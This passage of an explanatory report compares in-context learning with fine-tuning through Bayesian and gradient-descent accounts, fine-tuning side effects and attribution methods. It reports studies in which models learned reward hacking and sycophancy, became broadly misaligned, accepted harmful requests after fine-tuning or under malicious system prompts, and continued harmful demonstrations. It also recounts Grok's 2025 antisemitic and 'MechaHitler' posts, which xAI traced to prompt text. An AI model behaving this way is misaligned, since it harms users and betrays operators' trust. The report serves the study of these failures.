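$$p(y \mid D,x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c,D,x)\;p(c \mid D,x), \qquad p(c \mid D,x) \propto p(D,x \mid c)\;p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of the concept before the model has seen the prompt. Bayes' rule, on the right, multiplies it by how well the concept predicts the prompt. The model then averages the predictions of all the concepts, giving more weight to the more probable ones. (Xie and colleagues use an integral, which allows for a continuous range of concepts.)

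As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model was trained on two kinds of quiz. In careful quizzes, the answer to an obscure question is "I don't know" 80% of the time, compared with 10% in bluffing quizzes. The model initially assigns a probability of 10% to the quiz being careful and 90% to it being bluffing. The lines about Canberra and Mercury are equally likely in both kinds, so they don't change these probabilities. The lines about Whitby and Ludlow each multiply the odds in favour of careful by eight.

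| Demonstrations of "I don't know" | Probability of a careful quiz | Chance of "I don't know" about the inn sign, averaging both kinds | The same, using only the likelier kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 80% |

The third column follows the formula, and *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) argues that language models do this kind of averaging implicitly. According to *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), a model might instead settle on the single most likely concept, as in the last column, and its behaviour would then change suddenly. Bigelow and colleagues have fitted a Bayesian formula to measurements of real models.

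On this account too, the change is temporary, because the weights hold the starting probabilities and the next request starts again from 10%. The effect can also be broad, since evidence for a concept makes everything that belongs to it more likely. If careful quizzes in the training data tended to have longer answers, the model might start to write longer answers about Canberra.

The formula also explains why a reader can infer the wrong rule. The rules "decline when you lack the answer" and "decline anything about English local history" predict the four demonstrations equally well, so the demonstrations do not change the odds between them, and which rule is favoured depends on the model's starting probabilities. A fifth demonstration could separate the two, such as the question "Which explorer served his apprenticeship in Whitby?" with the answer "James Cook".

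Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can work this way in a simplified setting, where each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. Such a process would be unlikely to produce a prompt, because a prompt joins separate demonstrations. In a biography, for example, "German" would be followed by an occupation, not by Gandhi. Even so, the predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the evidence each demonstration gives for the right concept outweighs the error introduced by the joins. The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those behind the training data. In experiments on small artificial datasets, transformers and an older type of network both learned in context, but only when the training documents had such concepts.

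### Whether real models update consistently

A Bayesian predictor has to be consistent with itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. The order of the patients carries no information. A model could predict the outcome for the next patient directly. Or it could first invent results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict patient 100. Averaged over many such runs, the two predictions should be the same, because invented results contain no new information. In symbols, if $Z_i$ is the $i$-th result,

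$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n) \quad \text{for every } k$$

This is called the martingale property. Any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of its data as irrelevant must have it, so a model that lacks it is not such a predictor.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on strings of zeros and ones, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. After 50 zeros and ones, most models were consistent over the next 25 symbols they generated, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 symbols, more of them drifted. The tests with numbers and patients also showed clear inconsistencies. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty fell more slowly with additional data than it should have. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models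 is not Bayesian, but noted that their datasets were small and artificial.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that real models fail the exact test, but measure how much worse this makes their predictions, as the extra loss in bits compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 zeros and ones, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, with a small adjustment to keep probabilities away from zero. For comparison, even an ideal predictor has a loss of 1 bit per symbol on an evenly balanced random string. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple running frequencies, especially when there were few examples. The extra loss was larger on harder problems. With 100 examples of a regression task, it was 0.131 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model when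 there was one input variable and 0.318 when there were two.

These results are compatible with the violations that Falck and colleagues found, because Chlon and colleagues scored the next symbol after real data, whereas the drift appeared when models continued from their own output. The Bayesian formula may therefore be a good approximation for a few demonstrations followed by a short answer. It is less reliable for long generated text, where small errors can build up. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that further training with a purpose-built loss greatly reduced the violations, but this training changes the weights.

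### How the accounts fit together

Cognitive scientists often use Marr's levels to distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies these levels to AI but warns that neural networks make procedure and machinery hard to separate. The Bayesian account belongs mainly to the first level, since it describes what a good predictor would output given its training data. The gradient-descent account concerns the procedure, as does research on particular attention heads and task vectors, which tries to identify the steps a model actually takes. The implicit-update theorem is harder to place because it holds whatever procedure the model uses. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that it does not show that a transformer runs any particular learning algorithm.

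One calculation can therefore fit more than one account. In the slope problem, suppose the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero and the outputs contain random noise with the same variance as the slopes. The Bayesian estimate from the two demonstrations is then $10/6$, or about 1.67. One step of gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 1/3$ gives exactly the same number, and linear attention can compute it in one layer.

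The accounts have different implications for tasks unlike anything in the training data. If a model only identifies which familiar concept applies, demonstrations of a new task can at best lead it to the nearest concept it already has. A model that runs a general learning procedure inside its forward pass could fit the new task itself. Brown and colleagues left open which of these GPT-3 does, and the theorem doesn't settle it, because an equivalent weight update exists in either case.

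## Side effects: what unchanged weights prevent and what they do not

The second premise in the case for in-context learning, that it disturbs nothing else because the weights do not change, is only partly right. Unchanged weights rule out side effects on the parameters, but the prompt can still change the model's answers to questions it was not about. In one Gemini model, eight examples of bad financial advice made more than a quarter of the answers to unrelated questions reckless or harmful.

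### What fine-tuning can disturb

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on its training examples, but that loss doesn't measure how well the model does on anything else unless someone adds a term for it. Different tasks share the same parameters, so an update that helps with the new examples can damage an old skill. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe.

A model with two parameters shows how training on one example can change the output for another. Suppose the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both parameters are 1, so that the input $(1,1)$ correctly gives 2. A new training example requires the output 3 for the input $(1,0)$. Only $w_1$ affects that output, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The new example is now right, but $(1,1)$ gives 4. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new data, but this protects only what those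 examples cover. Training on both examples here leads to $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, which gets both right but changes the output for $(0,1)$ from 1 to −1.

A real model has billions of parameters and far more room to fit new examples without disturbing old ones, so training can cause forgetting but does not always do so. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text, and its scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But when Cheng and colleagues trained a model to admit ignorance, it began to decline questions it had been able to answer.

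Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unexpected effects of fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that models learn to refuse in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and a new dataset without refusals does nothing to maintain that behaviour. In research by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Hahm and colleagues, models trained to respond more warmly became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who were wrong.

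The most surprising side effect is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. Forgetting means losing an existing ability, but here the model gained a general tendency from narrow examples. Someone who tested only its code would have missed the change.

### How far a trained behaviour spreads

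Developers often train a model under a fixed system prompt, text (usually instructions) placed before the user's messages. The trained behaviour sometimes appears only under that prompt and sometimes appears whatever the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict which will happen. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, shortening the reasoning on mathematics problems, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

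They then tested each model under the prompt it had trained with and under others. If $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt $s$, and $S$ is the set of other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour, the narrowness of the change is

$$\Delta = B(s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s')$$

A large $\Delta$ means that the model shows the behaviour much more often under the training prompt than under other prompts. In one test, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so $\Delta$ was 16.6 points. Reward hacking learned under the same prompt was about as common under that prompt (69.0%) as under others (69.5%).

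To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody tells it otherwise, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training in a context close to the default would then change something that all contexts share. To measure closeness, they ran 10,000 web texts through each model before fine-tuning, once with each system prompt and once with none. They averaged the internal vectors at the last input token and calculated the distance between each prompt's average and the no-prompt average. Prompts at a greater distance tended to produce a narrower change after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

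A correlation across prompts could have other causes, so they also moved a prompt closer to the default by training the model to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt, $\Delta$ was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without that step. Ordinary training can have the same effect by accident. After a model had learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread further, and $\Delta$ fell from 20.7 to 7.4. One round of fine-tuning can therefore make the side effects of the next round worse. The strength of the relationship varied between behaviours, though, and both models are small, so distance helps to compare the risk of different prompts but does not predict how far a behaviour will spread.

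Changes made by training are hard to override with a prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that told the fine-tuned model to refuse lowered the rate only to 26.2%. But keeping the weights frozen is not enough for safety, because in the same experiment a malicious system prompt made the original model accept 76.1% of harmful requests.

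Careful fine-tuning can prevent much of the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a loss penalty for any change in how the model responds without a system prompt. With it, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on coding problems, ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42–55% of answers, even under a prompt that forbade it. The penalty cut this to 0.2% at most and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. A fair comparison with in-context learning should use fine-tuning of this kind where it is available.

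OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The system prompt for this personality called for playful language, and the reward that OpenAI used to train it tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creatures became more common in responses with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

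After OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, because part of the habit had depended on that personality's prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention them.

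### Behaviours that earlier training has linked

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created a side effect to find out where such effects come from. They invented characters with two unrelated traits each. One, called Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Another is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and a third likes owls and acacia trees. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopaedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, and trained a model to predict this text along with ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only one of the character's traits, which for Ducky was explaining science like a rubber duck.

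To measure the other trait, they sampled 100 answers to questions designed to bring it out. The trait appeared in 0% of answers after the documents alone or the questions and answers alone, but in 23% to 93% after both, depending on the character and which of two models they used. A model that had learned from the second dataset only to explain science like a duck began to urge users to let their friendships drift away.

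The link was fairly specific. When Qwen3.5-9B learned a similar behaviour in the second stage, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the other trait appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with 49–93% for the matching behaviour. Links could also combine across sets of documents. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a different character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the duck style and whisky. Anyone searching the training data for the source of these recommendations would have to connect two sets of documents. Once the researchers knew which trait to look for, they could train it away beforehand, and the trait no longer appeared.

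To test prompting alone, Hahm and colleagues took the model trained on the documents, skipped the second round of fine-tuning, and wrote system prompts that asked only for the harmless trait. The other trait appeared in 45–56% of answers. With the same prompts, it never appeared in answers from a model that had not been trained on the documents. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore does not protect against associations already in them, and a prompt for one behaviour can bring out another that the prompt's author does not know about. The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this if each character is a concept. Because Hahm and colleagues planted the association they tested, how often ordinary training data creates harmful ones is unknown.

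### What unchanged weights guarantee

Once the demonstrations are removed, the model gives the same probabilities for any prompt as it did before. Its output may still vary between runs because the program samples tokens at random. The probabilities are guaranteed to match only if every trace of the demonstrations is gone from the context, including earlier answers they influenced, and the provider has not replaced the model.

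For the same reason, one user's prompt does not affect the answers another user gets, even from the same server. Prompt caching does not change this, because it only reuses vectors that the model would have computed for identical text anyway. But a system prompt that a company puts in front of every conversation affects every user, so it matters a great deal who may write into the context.

An operator can undo the change immediately by deleting the text from the prompt, but this does not retract answers that someone has already read or acted on.

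Like ordinary prompts, LoRA adapters, soft prompts and steering vectors can be removed, and even after full fine-tuning, anyone who kept the old weights can reload them. Prompts have the greatest advantage when an unwanted change comes with changes that people want to keep. OpenAI could have gone back to an older model with fewer goblins, but it would have lost everything else GPT-5.5 had learned. An editor can delete one line of a prompt and keep the rest, although the remaining lines may then have a different effect.

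All of this applies to the model when the demonstrations are absent. Under the theorem on implicit weight updates, demonstrations that are present can change the answer to any question, even one unrelated to them.

### Bad advice as an example and as a document

Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without further training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the harmful text is enough on its own, or whether the effect depends on the form of the prompt, which presents the text as the assistant's own past answers and then leaves a space for the next one.

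The experiment used ten separate sets of eight examples of risky financial advice, and ten such sets of reckless advice on extreme sports. Each set appeared in two forms. In one, the eight answers were demonstrations, each following the question that had prompted it. In the other, the same answers appeared verbatim, without the questions, as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions on a broad range of subjects once after each version, so the ten sets gave 640 answers for each form and type of advice. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not inflate the totals.

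| Type of advice | As demonstrations | As documents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8–41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0–41.6) |

The difference had the same direction in all ten sets for both types of advice, but its size ranged from 11 to 44 points per set. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen demonstrations recommended cutting off friends and family at home. It suggested learning some basic phrases and making acquaintances when the same advice was in documents instead.

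Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so the model might have given misaligned answers to them because it was staying on topic. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions unrelated to money, risk, health or crime. The rates of misaligned answers were 28.6% for financial demonstrations and 31.4% for sports demonstrations, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. They also tried 35 new questions in four different layouts and found gaps of 51 to 68 points between demonstrations and documents. These gaps are larger partly because the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits.

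Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once, including the headings, the presence of questions and the open space at the end. To separate these, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight financial answers in different forms:

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without their heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as examples of what not to do | 0% |
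| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

A question-and-answer layout has almost no effect if the answers are labelled as a pattern not to follow. But an instruction to continue in the same style makes harmful content dangerous even in documents. With that instruction, harmful documents led to a 54.3% rate of misaligned answers on the 35 unrelated questions, for both finance and sports. The instruction is harmless by itself, since the rate was 0% with or without it when documents of matching length contained sensible advice.

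Models also differ in how much the source of harmful text affects whether they continue it. Liu and colleagues put harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini did so about equally often in both cases, between 45% and 52% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 continued the assistant's turns in 35.2% of answers for finance and 19.0% for sports, but continued the tool's output in under 2%.

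A model judged the answers behind these percentages, so Liu and colleagues had people check its judgements. Two annotators labelled 320 answers without knowing whether each came from demonstrations or documents, and agreed on 98.1% of them. A third person settled the six disagreements over whether an answer was misaligned.

| | Human rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, demonstrations | 31.3% | 27.5% |
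| Finance, documents | 0% | 0% |
| Sports, demonstrations | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Sports, documents | 1.3% | 0% |

Another person rated 80 answers from the later experiments, confirming all 14 that Claude had marked as misaligned and finding 20 more that it had missed. Each of those 20 came from a condition that encouraged the model to continue harmful text. The sample included 11 answers that Gemini gave after an instruction to continue. The rater judged all 11 misaligned, while Claude had marked only two. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so it cannot be used to estimate an overall rate, but it suggests that the published figures for these experiments are too low.

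The effect is far from universal. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 for a set of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and close to zero for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each was tested only 32 times with each kind of demonstration. If the answers were independent, a model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would still give none in about one out of 20 such sets of 32. Several smaller open-weight models showed no consistent gap even with up to 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. This is only partly reassuring, because becoming incoherent in response to bad examples is also a failure.

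More examples did not make Gemini worse. In one sweep with financial advice, the rate was around 40% with two, four or eight examples and fell to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The sweep used a single collection of examples, so the fall may be due to the particular examples added rather than their number.

The practical risk is clearest for systems that search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt. Liu and colleagues built a collection in which half the documents were harmful and asked questions on its subject. When the prompt presented the search results as evidence, 1.0% of answers on finance and 2.6% of answers on sports were unsafe. When it presented the same results as behaviour to follow, 18.8% and 54.5% were unsafe. The financial documents had a much smaller effect on answers to unrelated questions, and it was not statistically significant.

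What happens inside the model is still unclear. Liu and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with ordinary instruction-following, since a model that obeys a request to continue harmful behaviour will behave harmfully. They looked for an internal direction that controlled the effect in gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and found one that correlated with it, but steering the model along that direction did not change its behaviour as they expected.

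The difficulty for premise 2 is that a few-shot prompt works by getting the model to continue a pattern, which is also what made the harmful answers spread. Documents caused almost no spill-over, but they also don't specify how the model should behave. These experiments measured only misalignment, so they don't show how much harmless demonstrations affect answers to other questions, for instance whether examples of "I don't know" make a model hesitate when it knows the answer.

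### Grok in 2025

Grok answers questions from users of the social network X, often in public. On three occasions in 2025, xAI attributed Grok's misbehaviour to text in the prompt. That text contained instructions rather than demonstrations, but like demonstrations, it affected the model's answers without changing the weights.

In the small February incident, users noticed a line in the system prompt that told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. The instruction's effect roughly matched its wording, so this was more a bad change than a case of spill-over.

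In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, including baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A user who asked about a pitcher's pay got an answer that did not mention baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company reversed the change and promised stricter review. xAI also published its system prompts. The same month, Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the altered prompt was responsible for that too.

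In the worst incident, in July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Its engineers removed lines one at a time and identified the instructions responsible, which told Grok to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and keep things engaging. xAI said that these had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Liu and colleagues later measured a similar effect in the laboratory, where harmful text did little until an instruction told the model to continue in the same manner.

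Which lines mattered most is less certain than the statement suggests, and nobody outside xAI could repeat the company's tests. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a different instruction, added a few days earlier, that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July, the day of the worst posts.

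Deleting the text removed the cause xAI had identified, for every user at once and without retraining. When Grok came back, its replies to people who wanted "MechaHitler" to return described the episode as a bug. But xAI had also switched the bot off, reorganised the code around it and announced a filter for hate speech, and it launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The recovery therefore cannot be attributed to the deletion alone.

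Deleting instructions also could not improve the underlying model. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" in its apology, reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk gave a different impression in a 12 July post, included in Maginative's report (2025). He had spent several hours on the system prompt, trying to keep Grok from both left-wing answers and "MechaHitler", and blamed the failure on "garbage" in the foundation model, the model before any prompt. The two explanations are compatible if the old instructions triggered the July posts and the model's prior tendencies made such posts easy to trigger. In that case, removing the instructions returned the model to those tendencies without changing them.

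Copies and discussion of the posts were still all over the web after the prompt that had produced them was gone, and Grok 4 could search for them. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched for one and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by adding more text to the prompt, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

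## What people can learn by reading the demonstrations

Premise 3 in the case for in-context learning is that people can read the change in a model's behaviour and so adjust it. Interpretability here can mean three things: reading the change itself, tracing an answer to particular parts of the prompt, or understanding the computation that turns the prompt into the answer. Demonstrations are far easier to read than new weights, but tracing an answer takes extra runs of the model and can mislead. Researchers understand the computation only for simple tasks, mostly in small models.

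### Reading the change

An operator can store demonstrations, a soft prompt or a LoRA adapter in a file, but a person who opens the file can understand only the demonstrations.

| | Four demonstrations | Soft prompt for T5 | LoRA adapter for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | About 100 tokens of English | 20,480 numbers | About 19 million numbers |
| Comparing two versions | Shows which question or answer changed | Shows which numbers changed | Shows which numbers changed |
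| Review before use | Someone can check every line | Someone can test the model or read the training data | Someone can test the model or read the training data |
| Logging | The full text fits beside each answer | A version number, with the file kept elsewhere | A version number, with the file kept elsewhere |

Suppose a colleague replaces "I don't know" with a price in the demonstration about the Ludlow loaf. A line-by-line comparison shows only that edit, so a historian who knows nothing about machine learning can approve or reject it. If the colleague instead retrained an adapter on the edited demonstration, many of the adapter's weights would change, and nobody could identify the new price by reading them.

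People can also read the pairs used to train an adapter, which makes the advantage of a prompt smaller. A prompt with a thousand demonstrations is no easier to review than a training set of the same size. But the same training pairs can lead to different weights, depending on the step size and the order of training, whereas a prompt is exactly what the model receives.

Readable text is also less powerful than a soft prompt of the same length. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then looked for a prefix that would prepare them for a coin with a bias of 0.2. There are only 64 possible prefixes of six flips, so they could try them all. A soft prefix of six trained vectors worked better than the best of the 64. Soft prompts even made untrained transformers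 predict well, by pushing their internal vectors into states that no sequence of real tokens could produce. Translating such a prompt into words would therefore lose part of what makes it work.

### Tracing an answer to an example

The simplest way to find out which demonstration mattered is to remove one and run the model again. This is leave-one-out testing. If $f(D)$ measures the output with the demonstrations $D$ in the prompt, for instance as the probability of a particular answer, the score of demonstration $i$ is

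$$s_i = f(D) - f(D \setminus i)$$

where $D \setminus i$ is the prompt without it. For $n$ demonstrations the test takes $n+1$ runs. xAI's engineers did much the same when they removed lines of Grok's prompt one at a time.

The invented quiz from the Bayesian account can serve as an example. With the lines about Whitby and Ludlow in the prompt, the model has a 71% chance of answering "I don't know" to the question about the inn sign. Without the Whitby line the chance is 43%, so that line scores 28 points. The Canberra line scores zero, because it is equally likely in careful and bluffing quizzes. If someone adds two more obscure questions with the answer "I don't know", the same formula gives a different picture:

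| Demonstrations of "I don't know" | Chance of "I don't know" | Drop if one is removed | Drop if all are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 26 points | 26 points |
| 2 | 71% | 28 points | 54 points |
| 4 | 80% | 1 point | 63 points |

Any three of the four demonstrations are enough to identify the quiz as careful, so someone who removed one at a time (leave-one-out testing) would conclude that none of them mattered much. If an editor then deleted all four, the model would go back to guessing. Leave-one-out testing can also understate contributions in real systems. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents, a fuller calculation credited three roles with 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out credited them with 0, 8 and 0.

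The opposite error, overcounting, occurs when examples only work together. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, which equals 3 when all three inputs are 1. Setting $X_1$ to zero lowers the result by 1, and setting either $X_2$ or $X_3$ to zero lowers it by 2. These three scores add up to 5, although the result was only 3.

A common remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory. Instead of removing an example from the full prompt, the researcher adds examples one at a time in a random order $\pi$ and records how much each one improves performance $V$ when it arrives. The value of example $i$ is the average over many orders:

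$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(B_i \cup \{i\}) - V(B_i)\big]$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of examples that came before $i$. In the quiz with four demonstrations of "I don't know", each demonstration gets a quarter of the 63 points, or about 16. But in the function above, all three inputs get a value of 1, so the values don't show that changing $X_2$ would have twice the effect of changing $X_1$. Leave-one-out measures the effect of a single deletion, and the Shapley value divides up the credit, but neither describes the interaction.

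In *DemoShapley*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied Shapley values to demonstrations. They scored labelled film reviews, put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and had it judge the sentiment of financial news. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy was 65.2% when they chose by Shapley value, 59.4% by leave-one-out and 53.2% at random. With no demonstrations it was 55.3%. Averaging over orders also helps because removing a demonstration moves the ones after it, and a leave-one-out score mixes the effect of losing the demonstration with the effect of moving the later ones.

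Newer methods mostly try to reduce the number of runs. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method that repeatedly hides random parts of the context. As *Jevidence* (2026) explains, the method then fits a formula that gives each part a single weight. This formula cannot represent interactions between parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds terms for combinations of parts and reproduces the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately.

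In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that a program can estimate the leave-one-out scores of every token in a prompt using a number of model evaluations that depends on the required accuracy, not the prompt's length. The proof assumes that the effects of many tokens acting together are small, and the method needs gradients, so it requires access to the weights. They checked it on Llama-3.2-1B. Because the method estimates ordinary leave-one-out scores, it would still give each of the four quiz lines a score of about 1.

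What a model already knows also affects the scores. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on documents about cybersecurity and compared four attribution methods before and after. The context contained passages the models had trained on and passages they had not. Three of the methods score a passage by how much removing it changes the probability of the response, and their scores tended to fall after training. The passages were also ranked differently after training, and the two rankings agreed at only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers used the scores to sort passages into those the model had learned and those it had not, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

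They tested passages, but the problem likely applies to demonstrations too. A demonstration can score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the model would have behaved that way anyway. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding which demonstrations to delete, unless the operator later moves the prompt to a model that wouldn't behave that way without the demonstration.

### Whether a model uses what people see in an example

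Attribution shows that an example had an effect, but not why. For instance, a person reads "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" followed by "negative" as a lesson in what counts as negative, but the model may have learned from it only that answers are one word long.

The best-known evidence for this objection comes from Min and colleagues (2022), who replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that models of the time did almost as well. This suggested that examples mainly conveyed the form of the answer and the set of possible labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) repeated the experiment with seven newer models of about a billion parameters, varying the share of correct labels from none to all. Accuracy clearly depended on that share, and when at most a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples made the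 models worse. The models could also learn from consistently swapped labels. These models therefore do use the labels, but the result doesn't show how much the largest models do.

The effect of the examples' order is harder to explain from what a person can see in the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Order Matters* that Zhao and colleagues (2021) found GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. Lu and colleagues (2022) found that models' performance ranged from close to guessing to close to the best results of the time, depending on the order. Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported that small changes in format can also matter.

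To see how newer models compare, Li and colleagues took ten sets of examples for each of eight datasets, put each set in ten different orders, and calculated the standard deviation of the accuracy.

| Model | Same examples, different orders | Different examples, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |
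| Average of all 15 models | 2.0 | 2.3 |

These effects are much smaller than the early reports suggested, though the measures differ. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means that the best of ten orders beats the worst by about 6. Shuffling the examples matters nearly as much as replacing them. People can find a good order by testing. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled questions was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy. But an order that worked well for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so there seems to be no general rule for readers to apply.

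The text of the demonstrations is an even poorer guide when it includes worked reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples. The order of the examples mattered little for classification, regardless of how many there were. For mathematics and a set of detective stories, where each example included the steps of a solution, order mattered more as the number of examples grew. Arranging 64 examples so that each led smoothly to the next raised accuracy on one mathematics task by 5.42 points.

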